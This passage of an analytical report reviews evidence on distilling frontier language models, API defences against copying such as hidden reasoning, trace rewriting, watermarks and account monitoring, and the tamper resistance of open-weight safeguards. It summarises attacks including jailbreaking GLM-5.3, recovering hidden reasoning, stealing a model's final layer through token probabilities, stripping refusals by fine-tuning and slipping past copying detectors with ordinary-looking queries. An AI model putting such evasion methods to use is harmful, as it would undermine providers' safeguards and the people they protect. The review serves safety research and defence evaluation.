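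The gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models varies by task. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which the company had restricted access in April because of its attack skills. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, The Straits Times reports. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a harder kind of problem, carrying out a long operation across several machines. It completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

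Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had often reconstructed code from memory in a test of finding vulnerabilities in open-source programs, which is a reason to distrust some of the scores. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that such code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. The test did not forbid this, but a model that remembers a program may also remember its flaws, and would then do worse on code it had never seen.

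### Whether GLM-5.3 learned it from American models

CAISI's findings, as Anthropic and The Straits Times report them, cover how capable GLM-5.3 is and how far it lags, but scores like these cannot show where the model's skills came from.

The agencies state that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and they also name Claude Opus as a source. In June, researchers at the software company Graphistry had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.AI did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Graphistry only suggested this, but it did so about three months before the advisory and also named GPT-5.5.

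If GLM-5.2 was trained on GPT-5.5's outputs, it learned only part of what GPT-5.5 could do. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April and counts it among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, yet on one set of AISI's tasks GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The chemistry experiments would predict that a student model closes part of the gap with its teacher, but one would expect the same result from a company working on its own a few months behind.

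Z.AI writes in *GLM-5.3*, its published description of the model, that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". The company says that cyber capability grew faster than it expected as it did more of this training, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. This is the developer's own account, but if it is accurate, the improvement did not come from a larger or better base model.

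It does not settle whether Z.AI copied, because training on a teacher's answers and running one's own reinforcement learning both happen in post-training. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, suggests that Z.AI is simply strong at post-training. It notes that GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, yet competes with the leading models on coding tests. Both explanations could be true, since a company can fine-tune a model on a teacher's answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

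The comparison with Mythos is some evidence against copying as the main explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Z.AI presumably could not collect its answers in bulk, but GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it at building attacks. Z.AI could have had help from other American models, but it is unlikely to have imitated Mythos itself. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic had expected the ability to spread to many other models because AI in general was improving so quickly, an expectation that does not depend on copying.

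Irregular's finding about memory also weakens the case for copying. The code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed was open-source, and the model most likely learned it from public code in its pre-training data. GLM-5.2 has the same base model, so it presumably had much of the same code in its weights. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better use of existing knowledge, as seems to have happened with the students in the chemistry experiments. But a teacher's answers could have helped with that too, so the finding doesn't rule out copying.

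If the agencies are right about the volume, Z.AI probably did train on American outputs, and the outputs probably helped. The public evidence does not support any estimate of how much they helped. Nor does it support Anthropic's broader claim, made in February about the three companies it had accused, that their advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". That claim may be true, but Anthropic's post offers evidence only that extraction took place.

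### Missing safeguards

Anthropic also warned in February that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A student trained on permitted answers may well not learn its teacher's refusals, but its developer can add new ones, and Z.AI says it did. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A copied model's refusals therefore depend largely on what its developer wants. Anthropic believes DeepSeek used Claude's rewordings of political questions to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics, which would be a restriction Claude never had.

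Z.AI's safeguards do not seem to have worked well. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which ran these tests, competes with Z.AI, but Irregular also reports that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of its offensive tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when CAISI and UK AISI asked it to.

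GLM-5.2 had a more mixed record. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But it seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The agencies accuse most of the leading Chinese developers of distillation, so this difference more likely reflects how much safety work each developer did than whether it copied.

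There is good evidence that these models have weak safeguards, but much less evidence that copying is the cause. Publishing the weights has a more certain effect, because users can then bypass even robust safeguards, as CAISI notes in the same assessment. Users could do the same to an open-weight model that Z.AI had trained without any answers from American models.

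## Tests of limits on what an API returns

A provider controls what its own API returns, though it cannot change a model that someone else has trained and published. It can withhold token probabilities, hide the model's reasoning, alter or watermark its answers, and close the accounts of customers it suspects of copying the model. All of these limits also make the service worse for honest customers, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

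### Token probabilities

Token probabilities became a security concern because they revealed facts about a model's design. A language model calculates its probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal values. This gives the probabilities a mathematical pattern that depends on the length of the list, called the model's width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this pattern to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who studied the same weakness that year, estimated the width of GPT-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. The final layer is a small part of a model's weights and is not enough to run the model.

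*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers then restricted the probabilities, and that few deployed models still returned them by mid-2026. The restriction also blocks the method that Qian and colleagues used against GPT-4o, because that method needs them. It mainly hurts people who measure models. Evaluators must again estimate refusal rates from repeated answers, and developers lose an easy indication of how sure a model is of its answer.

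Withholding token probabilities does less to prevent distillation, because a student model can also learn from text alone. Probabilities help the student by showing which other words the teacher model might have produced. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of copying a model, none of which uses token probabilities.

### Hidden reasoning

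Providers also limit how much of a model's reasoning customers see. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows only summaries for its o-series models and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tried to measure what a student model loses when the reasoning is missing. A teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang applied nine defence settings to the same stored answers and trained a fresh copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each altered set. Jiang also scored the teacher's own answers after each defence to see what an honest customer would lose. The table shows the strongest setting of each kind.

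| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Student's conversation score (1–10) | Share of its own maths score the teacher lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
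| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

Removing the reasoning more than halved the student's maths score but did not harm its programming, probably because a program already contains the steps of the solution. Jiang concludes that removing the reasoning was the only effective defence, but that it severely harmed the teacher's performance, cutting its maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%.

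The fall to 12.6% looks suspicious. As Jiang describes the defence, the teacher works out each problem in full and the system then deletes everything except the final answer, so an answer that was right before the deletion should still be right afterwards. The fall suggests that the deletion often removed or damaged the answer as well. If so, the student trained on maths data that was mostly wrong or incomplete, and its poor score is weak evidence about the value of reasoning. A service that hid reasoning properly would harm honest users much less than Jiang's figures imply, but it might also offer less protection.

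The student's 31.4% was also well below its score before training. A copier who noticed this would discard the data and keep the original student, so the defence would prevent an improvement but would not cause the 36-point loss. Commercial providers also use a milder restriction than the one Jiang tested. They hide the intermediate trace but still return an answer, which can include an explanation. OpenAI's internal comparison of students trained with and without exact traces is closer to that practice, and its results were mixed.

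An API that hides a model's reasoning also has to prevent outsiders from recovering it. In July 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

### The providers' own figures

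OpenAI and Anthropic have since published self-reported figures for stronger protection of reasoning. OpenAI attacked its own models with automated methods that adapt to a model's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OKdiario, OpenAI used six attacking models, and the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

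If these averages held in a real campaign, collecting 1,000 traces from earlier requests would once have taken about 1,850 attempts and would now take about 500,000. Making 1,000 attempts would still yield two traces on average, but two traces cannot train a model. A low success rate therefore protects more here than against jailbreaks, where one success may be enough. The figure is limited because OpenAI chose both the attacks and the defence, and one better attack could succeed far more often than the average.

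On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from its live service was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would overstate the reduction if a copier had found an unfamiliar method. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited the result, and that a fall on Anthropic's platform does not prove that the distillers have given up or that they are not using other providers.

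Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake, it amounts to fewer than 1,000 in every million. Since 24 September, the company has also charged customers for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated attempts expensive but, as KultureGeek observes, may be hard for an innocent customer to accept. Some developers had to adapt their software because new API accounts can no longer edit certain parts of the earlier context. Anthropic acknowledges turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

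### Altered answers

A provider can also return the full answer in a form that is meant to be bad for training. In Jiang's experiments, this mostly hurt honest customers rather than the student model. Paraphrasing barely changed the student's scores, but it broke enough code to lower the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%. Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts made the student slightly worse at conversation and barely affected its maths, but it would have reduced the teacher's maths performance for an honest customer by nearly a quarter. With 500 maths problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so many of the small differences in the table could be chance.

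Jiang infers that a rewrite that keeps an answer correct and preserves its meaning also preserves its value for training. This is plausible, but the experiments are a poor test of it. The ten reported runs do not include a test of the student before training, and the student was already a capable model from the same family as its teacher. If it had little to learn from the teacher, no defence could have reduced what it learned by much.

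Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, got a far stronger result by rewriting the reasoning specifically to make it hard to learn from. A second model rewrote each trace while keeping the final answer correct and the text coherent. The researchers searched automatically for the rewriting instruction that did the most damage to a set of trial students. The best instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving students below 20% on both a school maths problem set and a competition problem set. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the school problems and about 22% on the competition problems.

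The teacher improved because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, is many times larger. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, so it should not expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer. Honest users who read the reasoning to learn from it or check it would get an explanation that the provider had deliberately made less instructive, and final-answer accuracy does not measure this harm.

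Liu and colleagues tested the same defence under other conditions and found almost no effect. They collected 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, most of them to general questions, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on them with each of three copying methods. Trace rewriting lowered the students' average accuracy on six standard tests by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. Antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words as it writes, lowered one student's accuracy by 3.5 points and another's by 0.8, and slightly raised the third's.

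The two results on trace rewriting conflict less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues tested students on the same kind of maths problem used in training, where worked steps matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues used mixed questions and mostly multiple-choice tests, on which distillation may not have helped much anyway. In a separate experiment with Llama models, their simplest copying method gave an average accuracy of 60.7% with 100 answers, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. A score that barely changes with a hundred times more data is unlikely to show the effect of a defence that spoils the data.

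At least one provider already alters what it sends. Libon and colleagues describe a March 2026 leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The leaked code silently adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions, so that anyone who trains on the records will also train on the fabrications.

### Why the assumed attacker matters

Antidistillation sampling did well in its original evaluation, where student accuracy fell by about 40% while the teacher's fell by about 20%. In that evaluation, the copier asked every question exactly once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues repeated it with the same models and 5,231 maths problems, but varied what the copier could do.

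The researchers describe a copier by the number of queries it can make, the number of different questions it has, and the API features it can use. They don't count anything it does on its own computers, because the provider cannot prevent it. Ordinary cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the lost accuracy without further queries. With at least twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the three weakest of five defence settings. They then allowed one extra input feature, which some commercial APIs offer and others have withdrawn. This added about 5 percentage points, and with larger query budgets the student came close to full recovery at all five settings.

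The defence was the same in every run. It had passed its original test because that test ruled out the things that defeat it, so the result did not apply to any provider whose API allows those things.

Libon and colleagues also give a good reason why the original assumption was unrealistic. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers will ask again when they get a bad answer. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, a customer needs 1.43 attempts per question on average, and this number rises as the defence does more damage to the answers. A provider that permits repeat queries for customers cannot assume that a copier will ask each question only once.

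In this kind of test, a defence's failure is more informative than its success. A capable copier can do anything a naive one does, so a defence that fails against the naive copier also fails against the capable one, at least for the same models and data. A defence that works against the naive copier may still fail against the capable one. Ma and colleagues tested two techniques that a more capable copier might use to get around trace rewriting, and both made the student worse, but they did not test a larger number of queries. Libon and colleagues studied one defence on one set of school maths problems, so the recovery they found may not extend to trace rewriting.

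### Marks that a student inherits

Some defences allow copying but aim to prove it afterwards. The provider hides a pattern in its answers, hoping that a student model trained on them will reproduce it. This could help in a case like Z.AI's, where timing and resemblance don't settle whether copying took place. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for the pattern. But finding the pattern would show only that the student had trained on the answers, not how much of its ability came from them.

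Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to plant an arbitrary association between two phrases in 10% of the teacher's traces. A student that has learned the association reveals it when asked about the right phrase. With 20 test questions, they detected the association in 99% to 100% of trials on three student models. With only five questions, the rate was 98% to 100% for two of the models and 55% for the third. The false alarm rate was at most 2%. Three attempts to remove the association before or during training made the students less accurate, and the association was still detectable.

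The false-alarm rates come from repeated trials with just three unmarked models. Testing many more would be sensible before using the mark to accuse a company of copying. The researchers also assumed that the copier did not know which phrases to look for, so the mark depends on those phrases staying secret.

Three marks proposed by other teams did badly when Liu and colleagues tested each with 1,000 marked answers and three copying methods. One produced no signal with two of the methods and hardly any with the third. The test for another gives a p-value, the probability of so strong a signal from a model that never saw the mark. In one comparison, the student trained on marked answers had a p-value of 0.18 and the student trained on unmarked answers had 0.03. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test would have missed the student that copied marked answers and wrongly flagged the other. With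 a different copying method, both students had p-values of about 3 in 100 million, although one had never seen the mark.

They also tried a method that needs no mark and compares a suspect model's answers with the teacher's on 508 questions. The three students trained on the teacher's answers agreed with it on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions. Four models not trained on those answers agreed with it on 28% to 71%. The model that agreed most came from the teacher's own developer, so the test seems to have detected general similarity between models more than copying.

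### Identity checks and usage monitoring

A provider can also try to stop the copier from collecting answers. OpenAI detected a campaign that began at low volume on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, it recorded 16,000 requests with a suspicious pattern from more than 4,000 users, and it later linked the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000. OpenAI had shut the campaign down by 28 July and then tightened its sign-up controls, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the extraction attempts succeeded.

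The suspicious requests came to about four per user over the two days. Anthropic described a similar pattern in September, when it accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. A provider that watched each account separately would probably have noticed nothing, so Anthropic combines evidence from many accounts, such as similar wording, payment methods and timing. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of an operation.

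OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable, and passes technical signs of these campaigns to other providers. The number of bans is ambiguous evidence of success because it also reflects how easily the operators obtain new accounts. Monitoring requires the provider to examine its customers' requests, and stricter sign-up rules will exclude some people who have good reasons not to prove who they are. Accounts can also be banned wrongly, and the false-positive rate Anthropic reports for its classifier does not measure how often that happens.

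Public tests of monitoring are much narrower than what the companies do. Liu and colleagues gave three detectors batches of 50 questions, without any account or payment information. When the copier drew its questions from a fixed pool, four-fifths of which were real users' requests to chatbots, the detectors flagged 0%, 5% and 5% of the copier's batches. When the copier used a method that generated its own questions from templates and follow-ups, two detectors flagged every batch and the third flagged none.

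Questions taken from ordinary users look ordinary, as expected. The false-alarm rates are also very uncertain, because the researchers had only four honest batches left for that part of the test. One detector wrongly flagged one of the four, a rate of 25%, and the others flagged none.

### A few thousand ordinary answers

The providers' best figures concern hidden reasoning, and the campaigns they describe involve thousands of accounts. Kaunismaa and colleagues improved their students' scores on the chemical-weapons tasks without hidden reasoning or thousands of accounts, by training each student on roughly 4,000 to 5,000 harmless answers. Five thousand is about 0.03% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese companies in February, and less than a third of the suspicious requests that OpenAI recorded in two days. One business customer asking 170 questions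 a day would reach 5,000 in a month. Jiang estimates that a few thousand queries cost tens of dollars.

OpenAI's 0.2% and Anthropic's 10- to 100-fold reduction do not measure this kind of collection, because saving ordinary answers does not involve extracting hidden reasoning. It does not require token probabilities either. Altering the answers might help, but a laboratory procedure is useful because its details are correct, and honest chemists are paying for those details too. A mark in the answers could later identify a student trained on them, but only if the student's owner published it or offered it as a service.

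Monitoring is more likely to work, because a small collection of answers is useful only if it is well chosen. The chemistry students gained most from answers in the field closest to the target, and Liu and colleagues' students gained nothing measurable from a larger number of mixed answers. A few thousand questions on one narrow subject stand out more than the same number of general questions, but a university laboratory or a chemical company would ask them too. The provider would have to know who these customers are to tell them apart, so identity checks for a few sensitive fields are more promising than limits on everyone's usage.

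No published test establishes how well this would work. The classifiers in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments screened for harmful content, not signs of copying. A proper test would collect the same few thousand answers through a service with its distillation defences switched on, train a student model on whatever got through, and measure the student's ability.

Even a perfect defence cannot protect answers that a provider has already sent. The developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so they did not have to query OpenAI's model for this data.

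## Tests of safeguards built into open weights

After releasing a model's weights, a developer cannot close users' accounts or restrict an API, so any lasting technical protection has to be in the weights themselves. Researchers judge such protection by its tamper resistance, which is how well it survives further training by a user. They have tried two strategies. One is to train the model so that its refusals are hard to remove, which aims to preserve its unwillingness to help with harmful requests. The other is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start, which aims to limit its ability to help even if it agrees to.

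### Refusals that are meant to last

During alignment, developers try to make refusals durable, for example by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and training the model to keep refusing afterwards. The people who design these defences have usually tested them against attacks they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open models, five of which included published defences, to the same nine kinds of tampering, and searched automatically for the most damaging version of each. A judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that damaged it most.

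Of the five defences, TAR lowered the worst score most, by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% without it. Some of its apparent safety may be due to reduced ability, since vague or muddled answers also score lower on harm.

The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous score on the general test. Without that condition, one model that had become more willing to comply with harmful requests looked very harmful, although its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

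Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, with similarly poor results. They then tuned one of them, Booster, against a deliberately weakened attack. On one model, it cut the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score after the full-strength attack was still at least 0.82. An inventor who had run only the weak attack could honestly have reported a near-complete success. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem across the field. Inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one update of the weights), but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

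Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that published defences against malicious fine-tuning also fail under simple attacks that were already well known. A defence's published resistance figure therefore covers only the attacks its developers tested, and an attacker will look for the easiest one left out. Until independent testers have tried a defence, it is safer to treat the figure as an upper limit on its resistance than as an estimate. Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences suppressing the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests without removing its knowledge, a problem that better tuning would not fix.

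### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested training data filtering on a larger scale than earlier open studies. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

Their filter has two stages. A program first passes every document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage, which takes almost no computing. The rest go to a small language model, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, which selects the ones to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document caught by the list, between 8% and 9% of the total,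 which inevitably included a good deal of harmless biology.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, which experts had written to be harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test, which scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this second test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

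The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. They report that the models withstood this, which is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

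This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any of the refusal defences, though it comes from weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions, and they say their models are not competitive with others of the same size. The tests also measured recall of facts, whereas someone planning an attack would need help with long practical tasks. A general test can easily miss damage in a narrow field, so the finding of no lost ability is less reassuring for a microbiologist than for most other users.

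Filtering training data does not seem to make a model less willing to behave badly. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns a fact about a virus from a few documents, which a filter can remove, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant. This hypothesis fits the results and implies that a developer who wants a model to refuse still has to train it to do so.

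### Supplying the missing information

Filtering failed as a safeguard when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

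This matters because many models can now search the web, so a model that has never learned a fact may be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with such a search tool could use it directly and would gain little from the model. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long task, where the model would help by finding twenty facts and fitting them together. Their experiment cannot settle the point, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It showed that a filtered model can still answer simple questions about a text it is given, but not how well it could use that information.

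### How much resistance is enough

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with other defences, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not a lot in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the text used to train the models, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run many more. The researchers think the real obstacle is finding good training text. The public questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

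Resistance also depends heavily on how one measures it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the largest filtered model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could.

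The two results differ by a factor of about 3,000. Differences in subject and model size may explain part of this gap, but the difference in how success was measured probably explains more. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, and the unfiltered model it had to match had received no extra training on those papers. To answer specialised questions, a model needs to know the facts. A claim that a safeguard withstands a given number of training tokens therefore means little unless it specifies the test that defined success.

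Glarou and Jaggi also tried to improve on filtering by using some of the removed documents, at regular intervals during pretraining, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The increase was only threefold for the smallest model, so the method may become more useful as models grow. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, and further training eventually overcame every method they tested.

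Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar trend with model size. They removed medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, and so lost less of the useful text around them. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered one, which suggests that developers can combine filtering with refusal training. These results are encouraging, but the models are tiny by current standards, and medicine is a much broader subject than how to build a weapon.

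### Testing a worsened version before release

A developer about to publish a capable model cannot wait for these questions to be settled, but it can attack the model itself before release and see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually tested the version they planned to release and reported how often it refused. Such a test shows little about an open model, because a determined user can remove the refusals and train the model further in a dangerous field.

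The OpenAI researchers therefore trained more dangerous versions of the model. They trained one to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without noticeably harming its abilities. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or in cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and computing worth millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

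The release version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the worsened version outscored human experts. But even the worsened version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", its threshold for serious concern. In biology, a "High" model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The worsened gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models were about equal on average on further tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation. The paper's summary that the model "underperforms" o3 therefore slightly overstates the biology results.

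In cybersecurity, o3 did at least as well as the modified versions of gpt-oss on every test. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals did not help, and the extra training helped only slightly. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools rather than a lack of security knowledge. In the hardest exercises, every model scored zero unless it received hints, so those scores did not show which model was better.

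Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The version of gpt-oss given hostile training generally scored highest in biology, though often by a small margin. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers did not give the other models the hostile training, which would probably have raised their scores too, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

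The study also hints that removing only part of the data on a subject may have little effect. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet once its refusals were gone, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. A model trained on half as many papers about a subject may still learn most of it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove all the text from which a model could learn the subject.

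### What the comparison can justify

These results support a claim about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. The claim is that in August 2025, gpt-oss gave a capable attacker little that other open models did not. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states this directly in the abstract of its ICLR 2026 version, which calls the net new harm "limited". The 2025 abstract said instead that the results contributed to the decision to release. The study is fairly good evidence for the claim, although OpenAI was testing its own product and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real task.

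The comparison with o3 is a weaker argument for release. The worsened gpt-oss was about as capable as o3, which OpenAI considered acceptable, but the two models can carry different risks because OpenAI kept control of o3 after its release.

Marginal risk is also a poor measure of the total risk that a series of releases adds. If ten developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the best open one, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have added 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Later progress supports their warning. In their tests, every model was clearly below the "High" level in cybersecurity, but about a year later GLM-5.3 nearly matched the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at building working attacks.

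### Better teachers after release

None of these studies tested whether an open model gains dangerous abilities from training on a stronger model's harmless answers, which Kaunismaa and colleagues tested in chemistry. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, but they were testing whether the models' refusals weakened. *Deep Ignorance* and the two studies of medical filtering used scientific text for their extra training.

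OpenAI came closest to such a test. Its researchers used o3 to prepare some of the biology training material, and they also trained gpt-oss on cybersecurity exercises that an internal predecessor of o3 had solved. Training on the solved exercises brought no improvement. However, the exercises came from the field under test rather than a harmless neighbouring one. The teacher was also of much the same generation as the student, so the result is weak evidence of what a much better teacher could do.

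The choice of training text could matter a great deal for the filtered models. In the chemistry experiments, Llama learned far more from Claude's answers than from textbooks. The scientific papers in *Deep Ignorance* are more advanced than those textbooks but similar in kind, so a filtered model that resists training on them might still learn from a teacher model that spells out every step. Using a teacher might also weaken the argument that good training text is expensive, because harmless answers cost very little.

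There is also reason to expect filtering to hold up better than other safeguards. The chemistry students seem to have improved mainly by making better use of knowledge they already had, and a filtered model has less knowledge to use. Which effect is larger remains unknown, but this would be fairly easy to study because O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers could train both on the same harmless answers and compare the gains, although these models may be too weak at the practical tasks for a difference to show.

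A test result is likely to become outdated sooner for a model that already has the knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that newer teacher models bring larger gains, so the worst case that OpenAI measured in August 2025 was the worst case with the teachers available that summer. OpenAI also doesn't control what other companies' APIs return.

Marginal risk, by contrast, falls as better open models appear. Attackers have less reason to use gpt-oss, so its release adds less to the total danger each year, even if someone could now make it more dangerous than OpenAI found. An outdated test therefore matters most for the best current open model, because attackers have no better one to start from.

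Nobody has measured how long a pre-release test stays valid. A developer can repeat the test whenever a stronger teacher model appears, but it cannot recall the weights if the new result is bad, so it needs a margin of safety before release. It could estimate that margin by training copies of its model on answers from several generations of teachers, including the newest, and measuring how much scores on dangerous tasks rise with each generation. OpenAI's comparison does not provide this estimate because OpenAI tested gpt-oss at only one point in time.

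## The dispute over releasing outputs and restricting access

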